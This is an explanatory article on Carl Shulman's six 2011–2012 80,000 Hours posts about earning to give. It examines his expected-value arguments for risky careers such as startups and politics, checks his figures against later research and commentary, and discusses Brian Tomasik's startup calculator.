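# Carl Shulman's 80,000 Hours posts on risky careers for altruists

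## The six posts and the idea of earning to give

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job in order to donate much of the extra income to effective charities. It is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within the movement, is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Between November 2011 and February 2012 it published six blog posts by Carl Shulman, a Canadian-American researcher, on how altruists should compare careers. In the best known, "Salary or startup?", Shulman argued that people who give their money away should place a higher value on risky, high-paying careers than people who spend it on themselves.

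### 80,000 Hours at its launch

80,000 Hours was less than a year old when Shulman's first post came out. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Will MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, both then at Oxford, started it in February 2011 under the name High Impact Careers. In *Benjamin Todd on the history of 80,000 Hours*, a conversation from June 2022, Todd recalled that their first talk drew 20 to 25 people and that perhaps six of them changed careers because of it. MacAskill spent his half of the talk on earning to give. Todd spent his on research, government and advocacy, and he said nobody remembered that half. The project took the name 80,000 Hours in the autumn, and on 22 November MacAskill presented it on BBC radio with a message about ethical bankers.

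MacAskill, who then went by the name Will Crouch, made the case the same day in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. A banker could earn well over £6 million, he wrote, and half of that would pay for several charity workers. Somebody else would take the charity job anyway, but the donations would not otherwise happen. The banker can also give to whichever cause turns out best, and some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others.

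One reader objected that this reasoning would equally justify a philanthropic hit-man. MacAskill replied with the doctrine of double effect, which permits a person to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A hit-man earns his money by killing, while any harm a banker does is incidental. This reply, if it works, relies on a premise about permissible harm that the original case for banking did not contain.

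80,000 Hours has since written a condition of that kind into its definition. Under the definition on its current page, *Earning to give*, donors must believe that their job is morally neutral or positive. They give a large part of their extra earnings, typically 20–50% of their total salary, to organisations they think are highly effective. The page's example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google. On a salary of $250,000, he could donate $125,000, nearly enough to pay two non-profit chief executives $65,000 each, and live on the other half. 80,000 Hours does not think earning to give is typically the best way to make an impact. According to the EA Forum, the movement's central organisations played it down from about 2015, partly because billionaire donors had arrived and skilled people had become scarcer than money.

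Earning to give is an older idea than 80,000 Hours. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached in the eighteenth century that people should gain, save and give all they could. Kaufman (2012), in *History of "Earning to Give"*, first traced the modern version to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik and then, after a reader's tip, to the philosopher Peter Unger. Unger argued in 1996 that many academic lawyers do serious wrong by staying in their posts when they could join a corporate firm and donate most of the pay.

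The name, however, is newer than Shulman's posts. 80,000 Hours used the phrase "professional philanthropy" in its launch notice, and Kaufman (2012), in *Professional Philanthropy*, complained that people took this to mean being rich and giving money away full time. In August 2012, members of a mailing list settled on "earning to give", which Tomasik had suggested.

### Shulman's part in it

People often call the six pieces guest posts, but 80,000 Hours lists Shulman in its author archive as "Director of Careers Research in early 2012". The two descriptions can be reconciled. The first post predates early 2012, and the title probably did not mean a paid job, since the charity that housed 80,000 Hours took on its first five paid staff only in July 2012. But Shulman did have ties to the project. In a late-2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*,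 a commenter described him as one of the experts behind it and advised a student to ask him for careers counselling over Skype.

His background suited the work. The EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* lists a philosophy degree from Harvard, study at New York University's law school, and jobs at a hedge fund and a global law firm. The posts are short, from about 900 to 2,500 words, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* gives their dates:

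- 15 November 2011: "High Impact Science", on how much good a researcher can do.
- 8 January 2012: "Salary or startup? How do-gooders can gain more from risky careers", on why donors can afford more financial risk.
- 17 February 2012: "How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?", on the odds of reaching high office.
- 19 February 2012: "Entrepreneurship: a game of poker, not roulette", on what predicts a founder's success.
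- 21 February 2012: "Software engineering: Britain vs Silicon Valley", on programmers' pay and job prospects.
- 25 February 2012: "5 ways to be misled by salary rankings", on the gaps in official wage statistics.

The six posts cover research and politics as well as money-making, much as the February 2011 talk did. 80,000 Hours later put the Prime Minister and poker posts among its most in-depth *Research reports*, and the EA Forum's *Earning to give* entry lists "Salary or startup?" as further reading.

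### Expected value and risk

Shulman's reasoning about careers uses a few terms from economics. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10,000, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $1,000. A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its expected value, so they would be equally happy with this one or a certain $1,000. A risk-averse person prefers the certain $1,000, and might well accept a certain $600 rather than gamble.

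Most people have good reason to be risk-averse about money they mean to spend, because of diminishing marginal utility. Each further dollar tends to add less benefit than the one before. An extra $10,000 can greatly improve the life of someone who lives on $10,000 a year but makes little difference to someone who lives on $500,000. If a person gambles to win or lose the same amount, losing would therefore hurt more than winning would help.

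A high-variance career has widely scattered outcomes, usually many failures and a few very large successes. If nine founders in ten make nothing and the tenth makes $10 million, the expected value of founding a company is $1 million. Whether founding a company is better than a safe job that pays $800,000 over the same years depends on how quickly each extra dollar becomes less valuable to the person choosing, or to whoever receives the money.

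### Credit for speeding up a discovery

Expected value applies just as well to careers that produce something other than money, such as science, the subject of Shulman's first post. "High Impact Science" opens with Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction, in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But farmers were already planting higher-yielding wheat and rice, and by 1970 India and Pakistan were growing nearly twice as much wheat as five years earlier. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had developed the key strain of wheat behind this "Green Revolution", and some people credit him with saving a billion lives.

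Shulman thought this was the wrong way to count. If Borlaug had never lived, others would eventually have made his discoveries. Continued food shortages would have pushed governments and companies to pay for more research, and fertiliser would have produced part of the gain even without the new varieties. Borlaug's contribution was to make the technology arrive years earlier, which Shulman still thought very likely saved millions of lives. MacAskill had reasoned similarly about charity workers, whose jobs someone else would fill. Applied to scientists, this reasoning greatly reduces the credit they get but leaves it well above zero.

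Shulman then estimated how many lives faster progress against malaria would save. Malaria killed over 781,000 people in 2009, by the World Health Organization's count. If progress against the disease will eventually bring deaths to zero, reaching that point one day sooner saves 781,000 ÷ 365, or about 2,139 lives. A year has some 31.5 million seconds, so reaching it roughly 40 seconds sooner saves one life. A would-be scientist can then ask how many seconds he or she can expect to advance the field over a career.

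This arithmetic holds only if the whole decline in deaths happens earlier. If yearly deaths are going to fall from 781,000 to zero, moving the entire decline one day earlier prevents one day of deaths at the present rate, whatever the pace of the decline. A discovery that speeds up only the last step saves fewer people. If 50,000 people a year were still dying by then, each day gained would save about 137 of them. Shulman wrote of leaping ahead in the process as a whole, so his figure is right for the case he described, but many research contributions speed up only part of the process.

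The rate of malaria deaths has also changed since he wrote. CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain* gives an estimate of 610,000 deaths for 2024, which is about 1,670 a day, or one every 52 seconds. The World Health Organization approved the first malaria vaccines in 2021, and 24 countries have since introduced them, according to its *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025).

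It is harder to say how much time one person can gain. Shulman proposed starting with what is easy to measure. The world spent $612 million on malaria research in 2009, so one can work out whether a new researcher or donor adds 10% to the field's resources or 0.01%. The next step is to estimate how much a given percentage of extra resources would shorten the wait, for which he could offer only rough judgement and the record of similar fields.

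His worked example came from RethinkHIV, a project that compared the costs and benefits of measures against HIV and AIDS. Its panel considered raising yearly spending on vaccine research from $900 million to $1 billion. If this shortened the 20 to 30 year wait for a vaccine by about five months, the research would be more cost-effective than deploying existing treatments. An 11% increase in spending would then shorten the wait by 1.4–2.1%. If the effect scales in proportion, someone who adds $100,000 worth of research a year for the whole period would advance the vaccine by a little under four hours. These estimates depend on the five-month figure, which was an assumption.

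Even so, saving a small amount of time can do as much good as a large donation. In 2022 Kaufman used $5,000 as a conservative cost of saving a life through the charities he supported. At that price, ending malaria one day sooner would be equivalent to donating about $10.7 million, assuming the 2009 death rate. This agrees with Shulman's claim that moving malaria eradication forward by several days could do as much good as donating millions of pounds. Few people can expect to give that much from a salary, so research is a serious alternative to earning to give for anyone with a talent for research.

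### What salary tables leave out

People who earn to give need to know what different careers pay, and the two posts on pay explain why official wage surveys, the obvious source, are a poor guide. Britain's Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings for 2011 put the median wage at £112,157 for directors and chief executives of major organisations, £69,952 for doctors, £54,924 for brokers and £44,552 for lawyers and judges. These figures are now out of date, but the faults Shulman found in them are general.

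The survey covered wages and some cash bonuses. It left out shares, stock options and partnership profits, through which many of the best-paid people in finance and law receive their money. Profit margins at 200 of the largest British law firms were typically 20–40%, and that profit goes to the partners.

The wages of people already in a job also don't reflect what it took to get there. British doctors first spend five or six years on a degree, and American doctors usually eight, earning little and with nothing to invest or donate. In investment banking and management consulting, firms either promote people or dismiss them, and most entrants leave within a few years. The jobs open to them afterwards therefore matter as much as the starting salary. Living costs matter too, since finance clusters in London and Manhattan, where housing is very expensive.

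The fault most relevant to risky careers is the use of medians. If nine people in an occupation earn £40,000 and a tenth earns £1 million, the median is £40,000 and the mean is £136,000. A donor who cares about expected value wants the mean, adjusted for their own prospects, but a table of medians doesn't show the large incomes that raise it. Some categories also lump together jobs as different as stockbroking and investment banking.

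Shulman also warned that whole industries can decline. After the Great Depression, finance took 60 years to regain its share of the American economy. People tend to notice a field when it is doing unusually well, so he advised assuming that its pay will drift back towards the average over the long run.

The software post applies this caution to a single occupation. British members of 80,000 Hours had asked about programming, and the national figures looked discouraging. Software professionals had a median wage of £36,634, 50th out of 422 occupations, while a survey put the average in Silicon Valley at $104,192, or about £66,000. Shulman also gave figures for the same jobs at Google in both places:

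| Pay in 2011–2012 | Britain | Silicon Valley | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software workers generally (British median, Silicon Valley average) | £36,634 | about £66,000 | 1.8 |
| Google software engineer | £45,825–£47,933 | £65,365 | 1.4 |
| Google senior software engineer | £62,350 | £85,783 | 1.4 |

Within one company the gap was about 40%, half the headline difference. Much of the rest presumably came from comparing a median with an average, and from the stronger workforce that Silicon Valley attracted. Even a 40% raise matters a lot to someone who donates whatever they do not need, though rents and state taxes in California would have used up some of it. A European who wanted the job usually needed an H-1B visa, which required an employer's sponsorship and was subject to a yearly quota.

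Britain's unemployment rate for computer science graduates was also a poor guide to a strong candidate's chances. Six months after their degrees, 17% had no work, the worst rate for any subject, but at Cambridge every employed computer science graduate had a graduate-level job, against about half at Middlesex. Shulman added that several acquaintances with physics or engineering backgrounds and almost no coding experience had found work in Silicon Valley within 6 to 18 months. This is encouraging, but they were only a handful of people, whom he described as highly intelligent. He also thought software appealed to altruists because an engineer could leave a salaried job for a startup, and return if it failed, more easily than people in many other industries.

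## Why a donor should value a risky career more than a spender does

The 80,000 Hours post "Salary or startup?" begins with Sam, a software engineer who earns $120,000 a year at Google and is tempted to quit and put his savings into his own company. The startup would mean harder work and might easily leave him with nothing, but if it succeeded, he could become far richer than any salary would make him. Sam cannot decide on these considerations alone. Shulman argued that a wish to help other people can tip the balance towards the startup.

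Shulman starts from the fact that founders' payoffs are very uneven but high on average. Because of diminishing marginal utility, people who would spend the money on themselves should heavily discount a small chance of a fortune. The value of additional donations falls much more slowly, because a tenth gift can vaccinate a tenth child. A donor should therefore accept some risks that a spender should refuse.

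### How unevenly startups pay

Shulman's figures came from the economists Hall and Woodward (2007), in *The Incentives to Start New Companies*. They followed most of the American companies that received venture capital, which is money that professional investors put into young companies in return for shares, between 1987 and 2005. For each company they estimated what the founders' shares were worth at exit, the point at which the company lists on the stock market, finds a buyer or fails. The average was $9.2 million per founding team, and the median time from first venture funding to exit was 49 months. Very few teams received anything like the average:

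| Founders' payout per company (2006 dollars) | Share of companies | Share of all payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1–10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10–100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |

Shulman's post printed these figures in full, but his summary of them is slightly inaccurate. He wrote that over 90% of founders' wealth came from the top 10% of firms, those that returned over $10 million. The share of wealth is right, but about 13% of firms returned that much. The error does not affect the argument.

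His estimate of yearly earnings has a more serious fault. He divided the mean payout of $9.2 million by the median time of 49 months and concluded that teams earned over $2.25 million a year on average, but a yearly average requires the mean time. Shulman noted that successful companies tended to exit earlier, which suggests a long tail of slow failures, so the true yearly figure was probably lower.

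The $9.2 million also has to be shared among the founders. Hall and Woodward had no data on how many there were, but thought three was typical, which would give each about $3 million. In November 2015, after Brian Tomasik pointed out a missing citation, 80,000 Hours added a note to the post putting the return at $5.8 million per founder, "including salary and other non-stock compensation", or about $1.4 million a year. The figure comes from Hall and Woodward's follow-up paper, *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010). Its abstract gives $5.8 million as the average "exit cash" and treats the founder's below-market salary as a separate part of the payoff, so the note seems to be wrong that the figure includes salary.

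Any such average depends heavily on the period. Founding teams whose companies exited before 1999 received about $10 million on average. The average rose to around $50 million in 1999 and 2000, then fell to about $3 million until 2003. Almost half of the 19,434 outcomes in the 2007 data were estimates, because those companies had neither exited nor visibly failed by 2006. Hall and Woodward gave them average values for companies in their position, which hides both the failures and the large successes still to come, so the real spread was wider than the table shows.

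Newer data also show very uneven payoffs, but with a lower average. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 248,454 founders of American venture-backed startups from 1987 to 2025. About 88% of them received nothing at exit, and the top 1% took 79% of the money. In 81% of cases the whole founding team got nothing. Even when a company exited successfully, a founder had a 39% chance of having already left with no payoff. Returns were much lower than Hall and Woodward had found. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better coverage and less reporting bias in the newer data. The average was still high enough that a risk-neutral person should take a pay cut of up to $350,095 a year to become a founder. All these figures describe companies that had already raised venture capital, which many startups never do.

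### What a risky payout is worth to a spender

To work out how much a spender should discount such a gamble, economists need a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value. The usual one is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). A person with coefficient γ gets utility, or personal benefit, from an amount of money x according to the formula

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

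Under this formula, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to x^(−γ). At γ = 0, every dollar is worth the same, so the person is risk-neutral. At γ = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from the next dollar. At γ = 2, they get a quarter as much, and at γ = 3, an eighth.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as much as the gamble itself. To find it, one calculates the utility of each possible outcome, averages these utilities by probability, and then looks for the certain amount that gives the same utility. Hall and Woodward did this for the payout to a founding team, and Shulman reproduced their results:

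| γ | Certainty equivalent of the payout | Share of the average payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million | 100% |
| 1 | $2.0 million | 22% |
| 2 | $0.9 million | 10% |
| 3 | $0.6 million | 7% |

At γ = 2, founders should be willing to sell a stake with an expected value of $9.2 million for $900,000. Split between three founders over 49 months, that is a little over $6,000 a month each, plus a modest salary, while Sam earns $10,000 a month at Google. But many startups never reach venture funding, and Shulman concluded that for a spender the two options may be worth about the same.

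The calculation assumes that the founders already have $3 million, counting future earning power as well as savings. Shulman's post doesn't mention this assumption. Founders who have less would place an even lower value on the gamble, since failure would leave them poorer.

Shulman wrote that standard estimates of risk aversion cut the value of the payout by over 90%. That is true at γ = 2 or above, but at γ = 1 the cut is 78%. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) gathered 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. The corrected mean γ was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Even at γ = 1, the gap between spenders and donors is large. In the newer data of Azevedo and colleagues, a typical potential founder with γ of about 1 values the payoff at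 8.1% of its average and should take a pay cut of no more than $28,197 a year to get it. A risk-neutral person should accept a cut up to 12 times as large.

Some evidence suggests that these calculations exaggerate the risk to founders. Hall and Woodward (2010) assumed that a founder earns a flat $150,000 a year until exit. In *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) used pay surveys from 2015 and 2017 to measure what founders who ran their companies earned. These founders averaged $85,000 in cash before the company had defined a product and $165,000 afterwards, even before it had any revenue. Founders of mature companies earned over $240,000. Founders can therefore live comfortably before an exit if their product works, and they usually find out within a few years if it doesn't.

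Allowing for this makes founding more attractive to spenders. Someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere needs $660,000 in savings before founding a venture-backed company is worthwhile, compared with $1.25 million under the flat salary. Ewens and colleagues also concluded that the risk does not deter people who could earn less than $150,000 elsewhere, because a startup would pay them about as much. Sam, who earns $120,000, is in this group, so he would hardly need an altruistic reason to start his company once investors had agreed to fund it. Shulman's argument matters more for people who would give up a high salary and for founders who do not yet have funding.

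### What the same payout is worth to a donor

Sam already gives some of his salary to effective charities. Shulman argued that a donor whose gifts are small relative to the cause he supports can often treat a certain gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. As long as Sam's gifts stay that small, his γ is close to 0 for the money he means to donate, though it may be 1 or 2 for the money he means to spend.

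Because of this difference, Sam can gain by donating only if he becomes rich. Instead of giving $10,000 from his Google salary, he could plan to give half of any proceeds above $10 million. Shulman compared this to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. He called it a "free lunch" because Sam's own spending, adjusted for risk, could stay the same while his expected donations rose greatly.

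In an invented example, Google would pay Sam $480,000 over four years, of which he would donate $40,000 and keep $440,000. A startup would have a 10% chance of paying him $20 million over the same period and would otherwise pay him $300,000. He donates half of anything above $10 million, and his γ for personal spending is 1.

| | Google | Startup fails (90%) | Startup succeeds (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
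| Sam keeps | $440,000 | $300,000 | $15 million |
| Sam gives | $40,000 | $0 | $5 million |

The certainty equivalent C of what Sam keeps from the startup satisfies

ln C = 0.1 × ln 15,000,000 + 0.9 × ln 300,000,

which makes C about $444,000. This is slightly more than the $440,000 he would keep at Google, so he loses nothing by his own standards. Meanwhile his expected gift rises from $40,000 to 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000.

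If Sam gave nothing away, he should choose Google instead. He would keep all $480,000 from Google, while the startup, with its full $20 million prize, would have a certainty equivalent of about $457,000. The gamble is slightly too risky for a spender, but a donor who faces the same odds should take it, even though nine times out of ten the charities will receive nothing when they could have had $40,000.

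The result depends on the probability of success and on γ. If the probability falls below about 9.8%, Sam is worse off at the startup than at Google, and at 5% his share is worth only $365,000 to him. With γ = 2 it is worth about $333,000. He would then gain $460,000 in expected donations, but at a personal cost of roughly $107,000, which a generous person might accept.

The example also assumes that Sam has no savings. If he had $1 million in the bank, failure would hurt him less, and at γ = 1 he should choose the startup even if he gave nothing away. The example leaves out taxes and the longer hours, and it assumes that he would keep his promise once he was rich. Above all, it assumes that he knows his chance of success, which no real founder does.

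Shulman concluded only that the gap between the raw and the risk-adjusted payoff is so large that it will sometimes make entrepreneurship the better choice. He wrote that the "do-gooder bonus" does not make risky careers right for everyone, since some people prefer stability and others have skills suited to professions with less extreme outcomes. Further information about a particular person or venture could also raise or lower the expected return.

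### Long shots in politics

The same reasoning applies to any career that offers a small chance of doing a great deal of good. In politics the prize is influence over policy, and Shulman's Prime Minister post for 80,000 Hours estimated the chance of winning it. He began with the whole British population and moved to groups with progressively better odds:

- **Any British resident: about 1 in 20,000.** Some 62 million people lived in the United Kingdom, and Shulman estimated that at least 3,100 of them were current, former or future Members of Parliament (MPs).
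- **An Oxford graduate: about 1 in 500.** Oxford awarded around 3,000 undergraduate degrees a year, and about six of each year's graduates would go on to serve as MPs.
- **A graduate of Oxford's Philosophy, Politics and Economics course: about 1 in 125.** The course took under 8% of Oxford's undergraduates but had produced more than a third of its MPs. Leaving out foreign students improved the odds to about 1 in 108.
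- **A top Oxford student politician who seeks office: perhaps 1 in 3.**

The last step raises the odds far more than the others but has the weakest evidence. Shulman looked up 22 past presidents of the Oxford University Student Union and the Oxford Union, a debating society, starting in 1974. He left out foreign citizens, among them Benazir Bhutto, who became Prime Minister of Pakistan. Ten of the 22 had pursued politics in some form, and four of those had won seats in the House of Commons. He could not trace four others and assumed that half of them had tried and failed, which gives four successes in about 12 attempts.

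The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 people. Even if they were a random sample of ambitious student politicians, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 61%. The estimate also depends on who counts as having tried. Four of all 22 presidents is 18%, while four of the six who clearly stood for Parliament is 67%. These people also left Oxford decades before any reader of the post would stand for election.

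Shulman estimated the chance of becoming Prime Minister from the record of past Prime Ministers. Nine of the 13 since 1940 had gone to Oxford, and Prime Ministers stay in office only a third to a half as long as MPs, so more people get a turn. He judged that a former student president who was already an MP might have as much as a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplied by the 1 in 3 chance of reaching Parliament, this gives about 1 in 300 for a president still at Oxford, and he put the range at 1 in 300 to 1 in 500. None of the 22 people in the sample had become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, so the sample doesn't directly support this step.

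If we ignore the good done in posts held along the way, a 1 in 400 chance of becoming Prime Minister is better than a safe career whenever a Prime Minister would do more than 400 times as much good. But Shulman was more cautious here than he had been about Sam. Charities differ in their room for more funding, meaning how much more money they can use before their best opportunities run out, and he thought political influence had a similar limit. A Prime Minister has so much influence that its most valuable uses could run out, especially for someone who thinks the most important causes are small ones. The 400th unit of influence would then do much less good than the first, and a donor would have less reason to accept long odds.

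## How likely founders are to succeed, and what career advice made of it

Some founders have much better odds of success than others, just as an Oxford student president had far better odds of reaching Parliament than the average British resident. Six weeks after "Salary or startup?", Shulman warned readers of 80,000 Hours that they could not expect the average payout just by founding a company. He wrote that founding a company is more like poker than roulette. The best poker player can lose on any given night, but differences in skill still predict who will win more over time. A would-be founder should therefore find out how good their own odds are, and not go ahead if they are poor.

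The average payout covers founders with both good and poor prospects. Shulman thought that evidence about a particular founder and venture could make the expected value several times higher or lower.

### What invention grades predicted

His best evidence came from Canada, where a government programme graded inventions for people who hoped to sell them. Assessors scored each invention on matters such as market demand, competition and difficulty of manufacture, and combined the scores into a letter from A to E. The researchers Åstebro and Gerchak reported in 2001 what had become of more than a thousand inventions:

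| Grade | Inventions | Inventors who carried on | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 24 | 91% | 12 (50%) |
| B: may go forward, more data needed | 45 | 84% | 7 (15.6%) |
| C: modest returns likely | 204 | 81% | 32 (15.7%) |
| D: doubtful | 657 | 51% | 24 (3.7%) |
| E: strongly advised to stop | 163 | 47% | 0 |

Almost half of the inventors with an E grade carried on anyway, and all of them failed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the study in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to illustrate entrepreneurs' unrealistic optimism. Shulman added that anyone who can act on bad news as well as good has an advantage.

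The grades partly caused the results they predicted, because low grades led many inventors to give up. Inventions with a B or C reached the market about four times as often as those with a D. Among inventors who carried on, the ratio was 2.7, so giving up explains less than half of the gap.

A more serious limitation for donors is that the study measures whether inventions reached the market, while most of a founder's expected value comes from the small chance of making a fortune. Inventions graded D accounted for 24 of the 75 successes. If one of those 24 had made its inventor extremely rich, a rule of stopping after a D would have cost donors more than the table suggests.

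### Track records and luck

Shulman also looked at whether founders who succeed once tend to succeed again. In fund management, past returns barely predict future ones, which suggests that most fund managers have little skill. In 2006, Gompers, Kovner and two colleagues found a different pattern among founders who had raised venture capital between 1975 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had listed on the stock market by 2003. Comparing otherwise similar companies, they put the chance of a listing at 30% for a founder who had already succeeded, 20% for one who had failed before and 18% for a first-timer.

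A past success therefore raises the chance by about two-thirds, although 70% of these founders still do not get their company listed. Having failed before makes almost no difference. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to use a first startup as practice, but the founders who failed may have been weaker to begin with, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

Shulman had reservations about the study. It left out acquired companies, and although the researchers reported "qualitatively similar" results with acquisitions included, he advised readers to assume somewhat smaller effects. He also worried about statistical bias and the role of connections, since founders with a past success find it easier to raise money and the best investors may give more help. This hardly matters for someone who already has such connections, which raise the expected payout just as skill does, but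 it weakens his suggestion that newcomers can improve their odds by working on their skills.

The same figures can support a much less flattering view of founders. In *You are a Lottery Ticket*, Ben West (2015), who was running a startup himself, thought that a rise from 20% to 30% was modest and that founders owed their success more to their industry than to their talent. He pointed readers to Shulman's post for "a different spin on roughly the same facts". Jeff Bezos, for example, had no background in selling books, but he noticed in 1994 that internet use was growing fast. West had dropped his own first idea, software for checking code quality, because similar tools had never sold well. He moved to measuring healthcare quality, where he expected the market to grow regardless of which companies served it.

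A commenter replied that choosing a growing industry is itself a skill, and that a rise from 18% to 30% looked like a large effect. West also cited research that supports the opposing view, in which a company's industry explained 19% of its profitability and everything else about the company explained 32%. He eventually agreed that the disagreement was largely about degree. Either view leads to much the same advice for a prospective founder, which is to look up how similar ventures have done before committing to one.

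Shulman's remaining evidence is weaker. He quoted the physicist Steve Hsu, who inferred that the three richest people on *Forbes* magazine's 2009 list were all exceptionally intelligent. Only Bill Gates had a test score, 1580 on the American university entrance exam. Hsu judged Warren Buffett by his school rank and reputation, and Carlos Slim partly by the fact that he taught linear programming as an undergraduate. If intelligence made no difference above an IQ of about 120, Hsu argued, the chance that all three would be in the top tenth of that group was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But he considered only people who had already succeeded, and to advise a clever student, one would also need to know how many equally clever people had started companies and failed.

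The profiles of founders at Y Combinator and TechStars have a similar gap. Both are incubators, which invest in very young companies and coach them in return for shares. About half of the founders they backed had studied computer science, and 27% had attended an Ivy League university, Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Without figures for rejected applicants, we can't tell whether such people do better or just apply more often. Shulman suggests a frank private conversation with an experienced investor, which is probably more useful than either set of profiles.

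### The odds of getting venture capital

The payout figures in "Salary or startup?" cover only companies that have raised venture capital. In 2013, 80,000 Hours admitted in *Should more altruists consider entrepreneurship?* that it had "little idea" of an individual's chances of raising it.

The following year, Ryan Carey tried to estimate these odds in 80,000 Hours' *The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital*. He estimated that Americans start 2–10 million companies a year and that 2–6% of these, or 40,000 to 600,000, hope for venture capital. Only about 1,350 companies a year receive their first venture investment, so the chance is between 0.2% and 4%. As a check, he asked investors, who reported accepting about 0.1–1% of applicants. Since a company can apply to many investors, the two results roughly agree. Carey's best guess was 1%, and he thought most founders would need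 months or years of work to find out whether they could raise venture capital.

At odds of 1%, an average payout of $5.8 million per founder has an expected value of $58,000, slightly less than Sam earns in six months at Google. But Carey's 1% covers everyone who hopes for investment, however poor their prospects. His upper figure of 6% came from a survey that counted new companies whose founders expected over $4 million in sales or more than 50 jobs, and many people expect that without good reason. Founders who had been through an incubator did far better. About 59% of them raised more money within 12 months, though not always from venture capitalists. 80,000 Hours also noted that some companies succeed without any venture capital.

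Chris Hallquist replied in 2014 that Carey's range was too low, and Brian Tomasik agreed. Y Combinator alone accepted 2.5% of applicants, and most of those probably went on to raise venture capital. It was also the most selective incubator, so Tomasik thought the share of applicants who found an investor somewhere must be higher. He was writing for people who could get a job at Google or Microsoft, and he put their chance of success with each startup at 30%, which he called "just a guess". The gap between 1% and 30% is partly because Carey and Tomasik had different groups in mind, but neither had data on the people most likely to read their advice.

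### Tomasik's calculator

In *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, Tomasik called "Salary or startup?" a seminal post and set out to correct three limitations. The post assumed that founders already had funding, treated every founder as a random draw from all founders, and in his view made too little allowance for risk. His web page lets readers enter their own assumptions and compares the value of the donations that a startup and a salaried job each produce per hour of work.

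By the calculator's default settings, each attempt to win funding takes 1.5 years and succeeds 30% of the time, so the expected wait is 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 years. A funded company takes another 54 months on average to reach an exit. The calculator multiplies payouts above $50 million per company by 0.7, on the grounds that most readers know they are less talented than the very best founders. It also discounts later money by 5% a year and gives less weight to each further dollar once a person has donated a lot.

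Shulman calculated a founding team's yearly average using the median time to exit instead of the mean. Using Tomasik's estimate of the mean, 54 months, lowers the average from about $2.25 million to about $2 million, so the mistake was small.

How long funding takes to arrive makes a much bigger difference. Before any allowance for risk or talent, Tomasik put a funded founder's shares and salary at about $6.5 million over 4.5 years. Spreading that sum over the wait for funding as well gives these averages:

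| Chance of funding per attempt | Expected wait | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Tomasik's guess) | 5 years | $684,000 |
| 10% | 15 years | $333,000 |
| 4% (top of Carey's range) | 37.5 years | $155,000 |
| 1% (Carey's best guess) | 150 years | $42,000 |

On these figures, founding companies beats a salary of $120,000 whenever the chance of success is above about 3%. But the table overstates the case for startups. With the calculator's default settings for talent, working hours and the falling value of large gifts, startups came out only slightly ahead even at a 30% chance, and Tomasik warned that other plausible assumptions would reverse the result. Startups would compare better for donors to causes with a lot of room for more funding.

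The calculator does not allow for founders giving up, although nobody would keep trying for 150 years. It follows Hallquist in treating each attempt as independent, so a founder who has failed twice still has a 30% chance the third time. If half of all founders had a 55% chance with each attempt and the other half had 5%, the average would still be 30%, but anyone who failed once would be more likely to be in the weaker half. Their chance would fall to 21% on the second attempt and 14% on the third. Founders who kept trying would therefore wait longer than five years on average, while those who stopped early would lose less. Tomasik recognised that a first attempt provides this information, but left out its value. Shulman's advice to quit when the prospects look poor depends on founders learning from their early attempts in this way.

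The calculator also leaves out the company's own effect on society. Tomasik thought that a more valuable company would usually have a larger effect, which could be good or bad. He guessed that a computer hardware startup would do harm, because faster computers would leave people less time to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

80,000 Hours was more hopeful, suggesting in 2013 that a founder could help a million customers directly, though only to the extent that the product was better than what they would otherwise have bought. A year later, its *Found a tech startup* cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators create $50 of benefit to society for every $1 of profit. If that held for a typical startup, its products could easily matter more than its founder's donations. But an average across the economy is weak evidence about any one company, and $50 of benefit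 spread among well-off customers may do less good than $1 given to a very effective charity.

### How career advice changed

The idea that donors should consider startups predates Shulman's six posts. Jeff Kaufman, later 80,000 Hours' example of earning to give, published *Found a startup; limit dance organizing* on 6 October 2011. He thought he should be risk-neutral about money he meant to donate, and he used Hall and Woodward's work to estimate the expected value of a venture-backed startup at about $2 million a year. He considered spending less time organising a weekly dance to make time for a company. In *Giving* (2012), published three days before "Salary or startup?", he explained that he lived on his salary and would donate any proceeds from his stock options.

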